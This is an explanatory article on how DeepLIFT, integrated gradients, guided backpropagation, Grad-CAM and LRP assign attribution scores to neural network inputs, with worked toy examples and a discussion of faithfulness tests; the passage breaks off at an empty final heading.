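# DeepLIFT, SHAP and guided backpropagation: how they assign credit to a neural network's inputs, and how faithful they are

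## What an attribution claims and what a gradient measures

An attribution method takes one prediction of a trained neural network and gives each input a score for its part in that prediction. For a network that classifies photographs, the inputs are pixels, and the scores can be shown as an image called a saliency map. For a network that assesses loan applications, the inputs include income and length of credit history. Developers use these scores to look for faults in a model. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) describes another use, which is to show a doctor which part of a scan led a network to its diagnosis.

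DeepLIFT (Deep Learning Important FeaTures), SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) and guided backpropagation are three of the best-known attribution methods. Computing their scores is easier than checking them, because nobody has a list of correct scores to compare them with. The case for any method therefore rests on what its scores are supposed to mean and on indirect tests of whether they mean it. Both are easiest to see in the simplest attribution, the gradient.

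### The network and its two passes

A neural network consists of units in layers. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and a constant (the bias), then applies a nonlinear function to the sum, z. In the networks discussed here, that function is nearly always the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which returns z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. A classifier computes one score per class, the logit, and a last step, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities. Attribution methods mostly work on the logit. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) also used the logit to search for images that a network scores highly for a class, since a class's probability can rise merely because the other classes' scores fall.

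A tiny network from Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, shows the mechanics. It has two inputs, i1 and i2, and a single ReLU, and its output is

y = 1 − ReLU(1 − i1 − i2).

The forward pass computes the output from the inputs. With i1 = 0.2 and i2 = 0.3, the ReLU receives 0.5 and returns 0.5, so y is 0.5. The backward pass starts at y and works back to the inputs, multiplying derivatives. The derivative of y with respect to the ReLU's output is −1. The ReLU's own derivative is 1 when its input is positive and 0 when its input is negative, so here it is 1. Each input enters the sum with a weight of −1, which is the last factor. The product is 1 for each input, so the gradient is (1, 1), and raising i1 by 0.01 would raise y by 0.01.

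In a network with millions of units the arithmetic is the same, and one backward pass yields the derivative for every input. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (Koenen and Wright, 2023) describes a family of attribution methods in these terms. A forward pass produces the prediction, the user picks the output to explain, and a backward pass under the method's own rules gives each input a score.

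### Sensitivity and contribution

Simonyan and colleagues started from a linear model, in which the class score is a weighted sum of the pixels and the size of a pixel's weight is a fair measure of its importance. A deep network is not linear, but a linear function approximates it near any given image, and the weights of that function are the gradient. Their saliency map shows the absolute value of the gradient at each pixel, using the largest value across the colour channels.

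The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) explains a bright pixel in such a map first as one where a small change would most change the prediction, and then as one the network is "looking at". The second description does not follow from the first, because how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in a feature is different from how much the feature contributed to the output.

In *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) distinguish attributions from gradients with a model of an investor's capital after ten years, C = 1.05·x1 + 10·x2, where x1 and x2 are the sums placed in two investments. The gradient is (1.05, 10), so the next dollar should go into x2. But if the investor put $100,000 into x1 and $1,000 into x2, then $105,000 of the final $115,000 came from x1 and $10,000 from x2.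 Both rankings are right, because the gradient measures the return on an extra dollar and the attribution measures how much each investment contributed to the total.

Researchers use the terms "local" and "global" for this distinction in opposite ways. Ancona and colleagues call the gradient a local attribution and the contribution a global one. Koenen and Wright call the coefficients of a linear model global, because they hold for every input, and the products of coefficient and value local, because they concern one input. It is safer to check what a score measures than to rely on either label.

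In the investment model, each contribution is the gradient multiplied by the value of the input. Gradient times input does the same for any network, scoring feature i as xi · ∂F/∂xi, where F is the output being explained. Koenen and Wright derive it from a first-order Taylor approximation. The approximation extends the tangent plane at x back to an input of zeros, which serves as the implicit point of comparison, and each score is that feature's share of the change along the plane. The scores are therefore only as accurate as the plane is over that whole distance. They are exact for a linear function. For the product x1·x2 at (1, 1), the gradient is (1, 1), so each feature receives a score of 1 and the scores sum to 2, although the output is only 1.

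### Saturation and thresholds

In the earlier example, y = 1 − ReLU(1 − i1 − i2), suppose both inputs are now 1. The ReLU receives −1 and returns 0, so y is 1. With both inputs at 0, y would be 0, so the inputs together account for a rise from 0 to 1. But the gradient is (0, 0), because the ReLU's derivative at −1 is 0 and the backward pass multiplies by it. Gradient times input is therefore also (0, 0). The function has saturated, so increasing either input no longer changes y once i1 + i2 exceeds 1.

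Removing one input and running the network again also gives that input no credit. With i1 at 0 and i2 still at 1, the ReLU receives 0 and y stays at 1, and the same happens with the inputs swapped. Sundararajan and colleagues use a version with one input, 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, where the gradient is again zero but setting x to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0. The gradient is zero in both networks because the output is flat around the chosen input values. Removing one feature at a time fails only in the two-input network, because either input alone keeps y at 1.

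A gradient can also mislead where a function is only nearly flat. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the mathematics behind these methods, gives the smooth function 1 − e^(−5x) as an example. Between x = 0 and x = 1 it rises by about 0.993, but its gradient at x = 1 is about 0.034, so the gradient makes the function's only input look nearly irrelevant.

Thresholds cause the opposite error. Shrikumar and colleagues consider a single unit, y = ReLU(x − 10), which has a bias of −10. At x = 9.99, the output, the gradient and gradient times input are all 0. At x = 10.01, the output is 0.01 and the gradient is 1, so gradient times input gives x a score of 10.01. An increase of 0.02 in x has raised its score from 0 to about 10. The scores add up to the output only if the bias receives −10, so someone who sees only the input's score would credit x with about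 a thousand times the actual output.

The gradient is still correct as a derivative. At (1, 1), no tiny change in the inputs moves the output, and just above 10, the output rises one for one with x. Someone looking for the smallest change that would alter a classifier's decision has good reason to use the gradient. The errors come from reading it as an input's contribution, because measuring a contribution requires comparing the outputs at two inputs some distance apart. DeepLIFT makes such a comparison by measuring every unit against its value at a reference input, so it credits both inputs in the saturated network and gives x only 0.01 just above 10.

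### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues kept the ordinary gradient but evaluated it at many points instead of one. Their method, integrated gradients, needs a reference input x′, which stands for the absence of the features (for object recognition they suggest a black image). The score of feature i is

IGi(x) = (xi − x′i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xi dα.

This path integral accumulates the gradient along the straight line from the reference to the input. The scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 points along the line approximates the integral.

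On the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) in the saturated network, both derivatives are 1 for the first half and 0 for the second. Each input therefore receives ½, and together they account for the output's full rise of 1. In the threshold example, with a reference of 0, the derivative is 0 until the line passes 10 and 1 for the last 0.01, so x receives 0.01.

The drawback is that the attribution now depends on the reference. Sarpong and Commey show this with the product x1·x2 at (1, 1). Integrated gradients gives ½ to each feature when the reference is (0, 0), but it gives 0 to x1 and 1 to x2 when the reference is (1, 0), because only x2 differs from that reference. The model and the prediction are the same in both cases, and both attributions are correct for their reference.

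Sundararajan and colleagues also argued that integrated gradients is the only method of its class that satisfies a short list of axioms. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and it supplies four sets of axioms that do single out the method within a class of attribution methods. Even with these axioms, the user still has to choose the reference.

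### Faithful and plausible explanations

Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions, but it doesn't guarantee that the way they divide that sum among the inputs reflects what the network computes. This further property is usually called faithfulness. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) describe it as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. They worry about a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge will believe it.

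They also imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with it because sensible-looking highlights would signal a correct answer, but they would learn nothing about how the model reached that answer. Better user performance is therefore not evidence of faithfulness.

Agreement with human annotations is also weak evidence of faithfulness. Simonyan and colleagues used their saliency maps to locate objects in a 2013 image-recognition challenge and had an error rate of 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner. That is respectable for a network trained without object locations, but it measures agreement with boxes that people drew. Sundararajan and colleagues show an image of a cabbage butterfly in which integrated gradients also highlights the leaf. If the network does use the leaf, a faithful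 map should highlight it, even though this would reduce the map's agreement with a box drawn around the butterfly.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement should play no part in evaluating faithfulness, because anyone who could tell whether an explanation is faithful would already understand the model and not need the explanation. This seems right for networks of realistic size, but it is too strong for networks with one ReLU, where anyone can check the arithmetic.

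Two kinds of test can assess attributions without human judges. A randomization test, such as those in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), checks whether an attribution changes when random values replace the model's weights or when the model is trained on shuffled labels. A removal test, such as the one in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015), checks whether removing or perturbing high-scoring features changes the output more than doing the same to other features.

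Even with people out of the picture, there is no single quantity to measure. Sarpong and Commey list several inequivalent ways in which researchers have turned faithfulness into a number:

- Comprehensiveness is the fall in the output after removal of the top-scoring features, and should be large.
- Sufficiency is the fall in the output when only the top-scoring features remain, and should be small.
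- Completeness can itself serve as a measure, which integrated gradients passes automatically.
- Infidelity is the average squared error of the scores as predictions of how the output responds to a chosen set of changes in the input.

Two of these standards conflict in the saturated network. If the scores have to predict the effect of removing one input, both should be 0, because removing either input leaves y at 1. If they have to add up to the change from the reference, they must total 1, so no pair of scores can meet both standards. Judged by single removals, the gradient is exactly right here, and integrated gradients, which gives each input ½, is wrong about both.

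Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, construct a case where the conflict is complete. Their model has four features that are either on or off. Its score is 20 when all four are on, and switching off features 1 to 4 one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1 respectively. They compare three attributions of this prediction, and treat the two features that each attribution scores highest as the ones it selects.

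| Attribution | Infidelity (low is better) | Sufficiency (low is better) | Comprehensiveness (high is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each attribution is the best of the three on exactly one measure. The one that matches the drop in score from removing each feature alone is the worst on the other two, since features 1 and 2 on their own produce a score of only 1. This happens even though switching a feature on never lowers the model's score.

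Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is an incompletely specified requirement. A list of scores can serve to predict the effect of small changes, to rank features, or to pick out a sufficient set of them, and the right choice depends on the user's purpose. The 2026 thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* also treats faithfulness as "an open validation problem", in which different tests rest on different assumptions. In 2020, Jacovi and Goldberg had already argued against a yes-or-no judgment of faithfulness. They expected that no method would ever be strictly faithful, and called for degrees of faithfulness tied to particular models, tasks and regions of the input space. In the four-feature case, the degree also depends on how the user interprets the scores.

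## Guided backpropagation and why its pictures resemble the input image

Unlike integrated gradients, guided backpropagation needs no reference and works only at the input being explained. After a normal forward pass, it sends a signal back from the chosen output and, at every ReLU, discards part of the signal that the chain rule would keep. Because of this modified backward pass, its scores are generally not derivatives of the network's output. Its maps look much cleaner than gradient maps, with sharp outlines and little background. Later work attributes this sharpness to causes that have little to do with the class the map is supposed to explain.

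### Three rules for a ReLU

Let z be a ReLU's input on the forward pass, and r the signal reaching it from above on the backward pass. Three methods differ only in the signal the ReLU then sends to the layer below.

| Method | Signal sent on |
|---|---|
| Gradient | r if z > 0, otherwise 0 |
| Deconvolutional network | r if r > 0, otherwise 0 |
| Guided backpropagation | r if z > 0 and r > 0, otherwise 0 |

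At a weighted sum, all three multiply the signal by the weights, as ordinary backpropagation does. No ReLU follows the last such step, from the first layer to the pixels, so a guided map can still contain negative scores.

A network with two inputs and two hidden units shows what the extra condition does:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2), h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2), y = h1 − c·h2.

At x = (2, 1), the hidden units receive 3 and 1, so both are active and y = 3 − c. The backward signal is 1 at h1 and −c at h2. In the gradient, h1 adds 1 to each input's score, while h2 adds −c to x1's score and +c to x2's, which gives (1 − c, 1 + c). Guided backpropagation blocks the signal at h2 when c is positive, and the signal is already zero when c = 0, so only h1 contributes and the map is (1, 1) for every c ≥ 0.

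Yet changing c from 0 to 5 changes the output from 3 to −2. When c = 5, the gradient is (−4, 6), so a small increase in x1 lowers y, but the guided map still gives x1 a score of 1.

The deconvolutional network also gives (1, 1) at this point, because both ReLUs are active. It differs from guided backpropagation when a ReLU is off. With c = −1 and x = (1, 2), h2 receives −1 and returns 0. The gradient and the guided map are then both (1, 1), but the deconvolutional network still sends a signal through h2 and gives (2, 0).

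### Pictures of what excites a unit

These rules come from attempts to find out what individual units in an image classifier respond to. These classifiers are usually convolutional networks, whose layers slide small filters across the image and record each filter's responses in a feature map. Many also have max-pooling layers, which keep only the largest response in each small neighbourhood.

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, ran a convolutional network in reverse. They set every activation in a layer to zero except the one under study, then repeated three steps until they reached the pixels. First, they reversed max pooling by putting each value back where the maximum had been, using locations ("switches") recorded on the forward pass. Second, they set negative values to zero, reasoning that the original feature maps contain none. Third,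 they applied the same filters, transposed. Simonyan and colleagues pointed out that ordinary backpropagation does the same at convolution and pooling layers, so the main difference is how the two methods handle the ReLU.

Zeiler and Fergus checked their pictures by sliding a grey square over three test images. The feature map's activity fell when the square covered the structure in the picture, which is direct evidence that the pictures correctly showed what the feature map responded to. The same experiment showed that a feature map and the classifier can depend on different things. In a photograph of a car, the strongest feature map responded to text on the car, but the predicted class depended most on the wheel.

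In *Striving for Simplicity*, Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) built a network without max-pooling, so it had no switches. Without them, the deconvolutional method produced no recognisable structure for the higher layers, so they introduced guided backpropagation. The gradient's condition, z > 0, replaces the switches by supplying information about which units the image activated. The condition r > 0 removes signals from units that would lower the activation under study.

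Leaving out whatever inhibits a unit is reasonable when the goal is a picture of what excites it. Springenberg and colleagues judged the results by how sharp and recognisable they were, and they stated that the method computes an "imputed" version of the gradient instead of the true one. The omission is a problem when the method starts from a class logit and the user reads the map as an attribution, because evidence against a class also helps determine its logit.

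### Guided Grad-CAM

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, observed that guided backpropagation produced nearly identical maps for "cat" and "dog" in a photograph containing both. Their own method, Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping), works at the last convolutional layer. Let Aᵏ be the k-th feature map there, with Z positions, and let y be the logit of the class. Each feature map receives a weight equal to the average gradient over its positions,

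αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ,

and the heatmap is ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ). Feature maps that count against the class have negative weights, so they reduce the heatmap where they are active. The result differs by class but is coarse, with only 14 × 14 cells for VGG-16, a standard classifier with 16 layers of weights.

Guided Grad-CAM enlarges this heatmap to the size of the image and multiplies it, pixel by pixel, by the guided backpropagation map. Selvaraju and colleagues tested it on images that each contained two kinds of object, asking 43 crowd workers which kind each map depicted. The workers were right for 61.23% of the Guided Grad-CAM maps and 44.44% of the guided backpropagation maps, the latter no better than guessing.

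The Grad-CAM paper also compared the maps with the effect of covering patches of the image, a kind of removal test, on 2,510 images. The rank correlation was 0.168 for guided backpropagation, 0.254 for Grad-CAM alone and 0.261 for Guided Grad-CAM. All three are low, and multiplying the Grad-CAM heatmap by the guided map raised the correlation by only 0.007.

This fits how the product works, because the heatmap selects a region for the class and the guided map fills in detail that would be much the same for any class. Selvaraju and colleagues note that the map for "tiger cat" highlights the stripes, which matter for recognising that breed. The stripes may well matter, but their presence in the map is weak evidence that they do if the guided map for "dog" contains them too. Adebayo and colleagues later reported that guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM both failed their randomization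 tests.

### Why random filters give back the image

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, explain the sharp pictures with a network that has learned nothing. It has one convolutional layer with N filters, a ReLU, and a layer of weights leading to the logits. Every weight is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean zero. For a patch of the image with pixel values p, the guided map is proportional to

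Σᵢ max(vᵢ, 0) · wᵢ · 1[wᵢ·p > 0],

where wᵢ is the i-th filter, vᵢ is the weight from its response to the logit, and the last factor is 1 if the filter responds to the patch and 0 if it does not.

With many filters, the sum approaches N times its average term. The average of max(vᵢ, 0) is positive. The filters that respond all have a positive dot product with p, and for each one that leans away from p in some direction, another that leans the opposite way is equally likely. The components perpendicular to p therefore cancel, leaving a positive multiple of p. Adding up the overlapping patches gives back approximately the whole image, provided that the patches have similar norms. The choice of class affects only vᵢ, whose distribution is the same for every logit, so the picture is approximately the same for every class.

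This requires both conditions. The plain gradient has vᵢ in place of max(vᵢ, 0), so positive and negative terms cancel and leave noise. The deconvolutional network keeps max(vᵢ, 0) but includes filters that did not respond, and the average over all filters is zero. Max-pooling changes this because the switches mostly point to filters that did respond. Nie and colleagues found that a random network with max-pooling gives a recognisable deconvolutional picture.

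The effect already appears with eight filters in two dimensions. Suppose the filters are arrows of length 1 spaced evenly around a circle, at 22.5°, 67.5° and so on, and the patch is (1, 0). The four filters at ±22.5° and ±67.5° respond. Suppose also that the logit of class A has weight +1 for the filters at 22.5° and −67.5° and −1 for the other two, while class B has the opposite signs. The cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how closely their directions agree, from 1 for the same direction through 0 for perpendicular to −1 for opposite.

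| | Class A | Class B | Cosine between A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (0, −1.08) | (0, 1.08) | −1 |
| Guided map | (1.31, −0.54) | (1.31, 0.54) | 0.71 |

Every filter has opposite effects on the two classes, and the classes' gradients are exact opposites. But their guided backpropagation maps are largely similar, and each has a cosine similarity of 0.92 with the patch.

The number of filters needed for a good recovery depends on the size of the patch. For 3 × 3 filters on a colour image, Nie and colleagues calculate that about a thousand are enough to keep the error below 0.1. In a fully connected network, each unit's patch is the whole image, so the required number becomes impractical. In their experiments, a fully connected network with 70,000 hidden units, on an image reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, produced a worse picture than a convolutional network with 64 filters.

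### What training changes

The theorem assumes weights drawn independently at random, so it does not directly cover trained networks. Nie and colleagues argue that a trained network recovers only part of the image. Its first filters mostly respond to edges, so patches without edges drop out, and later convolutional layers remove more. This would explain the clean outlines and missing background.

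They explain why the choice of class still makes so little difference by pointing out that two randomly chosen units in the first fully connected layer of VGG-16 have very similar histograms of incoming weights. They infer that every unit in that layer would produce about the same map. The inference is weak, because two units with the same histogram can have their large weights on different features.

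Their experiments are more convincing. Over 10,000 images, the maps for two randomly chosen classes differed far less under guided backpropagation than under the plain gradient. In another test, they loaded trained weights into the convolutional layers of VGG-16 and left the fully connected layers random. The guided maps looked almost the same as those of the fully trained network, even though a network with random final layers cannot classify images. When they randomized only the first convolutional layer, the map became blurry.

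Guided maps therefore depend on the model, but mainly on its convolutional filters. This helps explain another result from Selvaraju and colleagues, who asked crowd workers to compare VGG-16 with AlexNet, an older and less accurate classifier. The workers saw maps from both networks for images that both had classified correctly. With guided backpropagation maps, their ratings averaged 1.00 on a scale from −2 to 2, where positive scores favoured VGG-16. The two networks have different filters, so people could tell them apart without learning why either had chosen its class.

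### Chains of non-negative matrices

Other methods with modified backward passes are also insensitive to the choice of class. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the value of the logit and divides it among the units of the layer below, then repeats this down to the pixels. Each unit's relevance goes to its inputs in proportion to what they contributed to its weighted sum. In networks with only ReLUs, max-pooling and weighted sums, the basic version is equivalent to gradient times input. A popular variant, the z⁺-rule, counts only positive contributions. If aᵢ is the activation of input i and wᵢⱼ its weight to unit j, then input i receives the share

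max(wᵢⱼaᵢ, 0) / Σₖ max(wₖⱼaₖ, 0)

of unit j's relevance.

Under this rule, each layer multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) prove that a long product of such matrices approaches a rank-one matrix, whose columns all point in the same direction. Powers of a single matrix M illustrate this.

| Product | Columns | Cosine between columns |
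|---|---|---|
| M | (2, 1) and (1, 2) | 0.8 |
| M² | (5, 4) and (4, 5) | 0.976 |
| M³ | (14, 13) and (13, 14) | 0.997 |

If all the relevance starts on the first of two units, three layers turn it into (14, 13). If it all starts on the second, they turn it into (13, 14). After scaling for display, the two maps would look almost identical.

Repeating one matrix is the easier case, since powers of many matrices with negative entries behave the same way. In the general case, the matrices being multiplied differ. Each new column is a sum of the old columns with non-negative weights, so it lies between them, and the widest angle between columns can never grow. The proof requires the matrices to converge to a limit in which no column is zero and no two columns are perpendicular.

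The theorem describes an infinite product, but a real network has a finite number of layers, so Sixt and colleagues devised a measure called cosine similarity convergence. They replace the relevance at a late layer with two random vectors, send both back under the method's rules, and record the cosine between them at each earlier layer. A value near 1 means that the later layers can no longer change the direction of the map. They tested 200 images, with five random vectors each, on a small six-layer network, VGG-16 and the deeper ResNet-50.

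Nearly all the modified methods tested reached a cosine of at least 0.99. The exceptions were DeepLIFT, the basic version of LRP, and an LRP variant that gives heavy weight to negative contributions and converged less on VGG-16. Even in the six-layer network, the median cosine for the z⁺-rule was within a millionth of 1. As a result, the converging methods produced almost the same map for a random class as for the correct one.

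Guided backpropagation fails for a different reason. Its weight matrices have both positive and negative entries, and its backward pass is not linear, so it can't be written as a fixed chain of matrices. The two-unit network at (2, 1) shows this nonlinearity. The map for y is (1, 1), so a linear rule would give (−1, −1) for −y. Guided backpropagation instead blocks h1, passes the signal c through h2, and gives (c, −c). For guided backpropagation, Sixt and colleagues cite the analysis by Nie and colleagues and report results that agree with it.

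DeepLIFT does not converge in this way because its positive and negative scores can mix. It keeps them separate for some purposes, but at a weighted sum, a unit's positive score combines positive scores passed through positive weights with negative scores passed through negative weights. Sixt and colleagues tested this explanation by removing the mixing, so that positive scores passed only through positive weights and negative scores only through negative ones. Both chains then reduce to products of non-negative matrices, since multiplying two matrices with no positive entries gives one with no negative entries. The altered DeepLIFT converged, and was among the fastest of all the methods to do so. This is good evidence that the mixing prevents convergence, although a method that avoids this fault can still be unfaithful in other ways.

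Some proposed fixes to LRP use the basic rule in the fully connected layers and a converging rule in the convolutional layers. Sixt and colleagues found that, with these fixes, the later layers of VGG-16 could brighten or darken whole regions of the map but not change the detail within them. Guided Grad-CAM has much the same limitation.

### Filtering out negative terms

In *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) group guided backpropagation and the z⁺-rule under what they call a negative filtering rule. Both methods delete terms from the ordinary backward pass, and the deletion always increases the inner product between the backward signal and the activations of the layer it reaches. In the two-unit network, the inner product of the gradient with the input is 2(1 − c) + (1 + c) = 3 − c, which is the output. Deleting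 the negative term −c leaves 3, the inner product of the guided backpropagation map (1, 1) with the input (2, 1). For c = 5, the deletion raises the cosine between map and input from −0.12 to 0.95.

They prove two results about this alignment, each for a network with one hidden layer. The first is that the map approximates the input if there are enough hidden units and their weights are random, with mean zero and no preferred direction. This extends the theorem of Nie and colleagues beyond normal distributions and beyond guided backpropagation. The second result is relevant to deeper networks, where the layers above have already filtered the signal that reaches a layer. If the units' weight vectors are perpendicular to each other and equally long, a signal aligned with the hidden activations gives a map at least as close to the input as a random signal would. Alignment in the upper layers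 therefore helps alignment below. Random weights in high dimensions nearly meet these conditions. The weights of a trained VGG-16 meet them less well, and its maps are correspondingly less like the input.

Zheng and colleagues also tested their account against the rank-one explanation, which they take to imply that no change to the top layers should alter the map. Replacing the top weights with random ones left the maps largely intact, but setting nearly all of those weights to zero removed much of the maps' content. This suggests that randomization has little effect partly because random weights still preserve alignment. The result does not clearly refute Sixt and colleagues, who expect only partial convergence in a finite network, so a sufficiently drastic change could still alter the map.

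Zheng and colleagues draw a more favourable conclusion than Nie and colleagues from the same mathematics. In their view, a guided map shows the information in the input that the network used, and should not be read as a list of importance scores. This would explain why removing high-scoring pixels often changes the prediction, because those pixels feed many active units. They also fed guided maps back into a classifier as if they were images, and measured how much the evidence for the predicted class changed. The classifier was more often right on images where the map alone preserved that evidence.

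The word "used" is too strong when the question is why the network preferred one class to another. In the two-unit network, h2 is active and lowers the output by c, but the map does not show this effect.

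## DeepLIFT: contributions measured from a reference

Unlike guided backpropagation, DeepLIFT keeps negative signals. It replaces the derivative with a comparison between two runs of the network, one on the input being explained and one on a reference input. It then divides the difference between the two outputs among the input features as their scores. Shrikumar and colleagues suggest choosing a reference by asking what one wants to measure differences against.

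### Differences, contributions and multipliers

Let t be the activation of any unit, and t⁰ its activation when the network runs on the reference. The unit's difference-from-reference is Δt = t − t⁰. If the units x₁, …, xₙ are enough to compute t, DeepLIFT gives each of them a contribution C(xᵢ, t), and the contributions must satisfy

Σᵢ C(xᵢ, t) = Δt.

This is completeness, which DeepLIFT imposes at every layer as well as between the input and the output. Shrikumar and colleagues call it summation-to-delta.

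A multiplier is a contribution divided by the difference that caused it, m(x, t) = C(x, t)/Δx. It resembles a derivative, but for a change of finite size, and it obeys the same chain rule. If the units yⱼ lie between x and t, then

m(x, t) = Σⱼ m(x, yⱼ) · m(yⱼ, t).

DeepLIFT therefore needs rules only for single steps, from a unit to its immediate inputs, and a backward pass combines them.

The Linear rule covers weighted sums. If y = b + Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ, then Δy = Σᵢ wᵢΔxᵢ, because the bias b is the same in both runs and cancels. Each input contributes wᵢΔxᵢ, so its multiplier is its weight.

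The Rescale rule covers functions of a single input, such as the ReLU. If y = f(x), then x must account for all of Δy, so

m(x, y) = Δy/Δx.

On a graph of f, this is the slope of the straight line between the reference point and the actual point, while the derivative is the slope at the actual point. When Δx is close to zero, the division becomes unstable, so DeepLIFT uses the derivative instead.

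### One backward pass

The saturated network y = 1 − ReLU(1 − i1 − i2) has a gradient of zero at (1, 1). DeepLIFT starts by running the network twice, once on the input (1, 1) and once on the reference (0, 0).

| | Reference (0, 0) | Input (1, 1) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| z = 1 − i1 − i2 | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| h = ReLU(z) | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| y = 1 − h | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The backward pass begins at y. The multiplier from h to y is the weight, −1. The Rescale rule sets the multiplier from z to h to the change in h divided by the change in z, which is −1/−2 = 0.5, whereas the derivative was 0. The multiplier from each input to z is also the weight, −1. The product of the three multipliers is 0.5, and each input differs from its reference by 1, so each contributes 0.5. These contributions add up to the full rise of 1 in y.

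Integrated gradients gave the same scores but took more computation, since DeepLIFT needs only two forward passes and one backward pass. Ancona and colleagues explain that integrated gradients averages the gradient of the whole network along a line, whereas DeepLIFT takes the average gradient of each nonlinearity separately and multiplies these averages together. The product of averages generally differs from the average of the products, so the methods can disagree. In their experiments, the two methods' scores were highly correlated, except on a network that multiplies activations together.

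The threshold example, y = ReLU(x − 10), works the same way. With a reference of 0, the ReLU's input rises from −10 to 0.01 when x is 10.01, and its output rises from 0 to 0.01. The multiplier is 0.01/10.01, and multiplying it by the change in x gives a contribution of 0.01, equal to the output. The contribution is 0 until x reaches 10 and grows from there without the jump to 10 that gradient times input showed. DeepLIFT assigns no score to the bias.

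### Inputs that cancel each other

One ReLU is enough to compute the minimum of two numbers:

o = i1 − ReLU(i1 − i2).

At (5, 3) the ReLU returns 2 and o is 3. With a reference of (0, 0), the ReLU's input and output both change by 2, so its Rescale multiplier is 1. Input i1 reaches o directly, with a multiplier of 1, and through the ReLU, with a multiplier of −1. The two multipliers cancel, so i1 receives a contribution of 0. Input i2 reaches o only through the ReLU, with a multiplier of (−1) × (−1) = 1, so it receives a contribution of 3.

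These scores satisfy completeness, but they don't show that both inputs matter, since setting either to 0 lowers the minimum to 0. Gradient times input and integrated gradients also give (0, 3). Guided backpropagation blocks the negative signal at the ReLU and gives (1, 0), so it highlights only the larger input.

Rescale goes wrong because it applies one multiplier to the net change of 2, as though the ReLU passed on 5 from i1 and −3 from i2 in full. But without i1, the ReLU would receive −3 and return 0, as it does at the reference. So i2 affects the ReLU's output only by cancelling part of what i1 adds.

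The RevealCancel rule separates the positive part Δx⁺ of the change in a unit's input from the negative part Δx⁻. It then averages the effect of each part over the two orders in which they can be added:

Δy⁺ = ½[f(x⁰ + Δx⁺) − f(x⁰)] + ½[f(x⁰ + Δx⁺ + Δx⁻) − f(x⁰ + Δx⁻)]

Δy⁻ = ½[f(x⁰ + Δx⁻) − f(x⁰)] + ½[f(x⁰ + Δx⁺ + Δx⁻) − f(x⁰ + Δx⁺)]

The multipliers are m⁺ = Δy⁺/Δx⁺ and m⁻ = Δy⁻/Δx⁻. In the minimum network, the parts at the ReLU are Δx⁺ = 5 and Δx⁻ = −3, and they change the ReLU's output as follows.

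| Part | Effect if added first | Effect if added second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, from i1 | 5 | 2 | 3.5 |
| −3, from i2 | 0 | −3 | −1.5 |

The ReLU enters o with a weight of −1, so i1 receives 5 − 3.5 = 1.5. i2 also receives 1.5, so each input gets half the output. In the saturated network, every change at the ReLU is negative. RevealCancel therefore has no positive changes to separate from the negative ones, and it gives each input 0.5, as Rescale does.

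In a deep network, DeepLIFT has to track the positive and negative parts separately through every layer. At a weighted sum, each term wᵢΔxᵢ goes into the positive part of Δy if it is positive and into the negative part if it is negative. If a unit's own two parts cancel exactly, Δxᵢ = 0 and the unit would pass no credit to the units below it. In that case the Linear rule uses half of wᵢ as the multiplier towards each part of Δy, so that credit can still pass through the unit.

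RevealCancel averages over orders, which makes it a two-group case of the Shapley value, defined in the next section. It then splits each group's effect among its terms in proportion to their size. Suppose a ReLU without a bias adds inputs of 4, 2 and −3, all with a reference of 0. RevealCancel assigns them contributions of 3, 1.5 and −1.5. Their individual Shapley values, found by adding the inputs one at a time and averaging over all six orders, are about 3.17, 1.67 and −1.83.

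Rescale is still preferable where a unit's threshold suppresses noise. Take a unit with a bias of −10 that receives 12 from one input and −5 from another, with references of 0. The total is −3, so the unit stays off, and Rescale gives both inputs 0. RevealCancel gives them 1 and −1, because the 12 alone would have turned the unit on with an output of 2. If the unit detects a pattern, these scores are noise when the two values are only chance fluctuations, but reflect a real cancellation when the −5 is real evidence against the pattern. RevealCancel gives the same scores in both cases, so the user has to decide which case is more likely in a given layer.

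### Logits instead of probabilities

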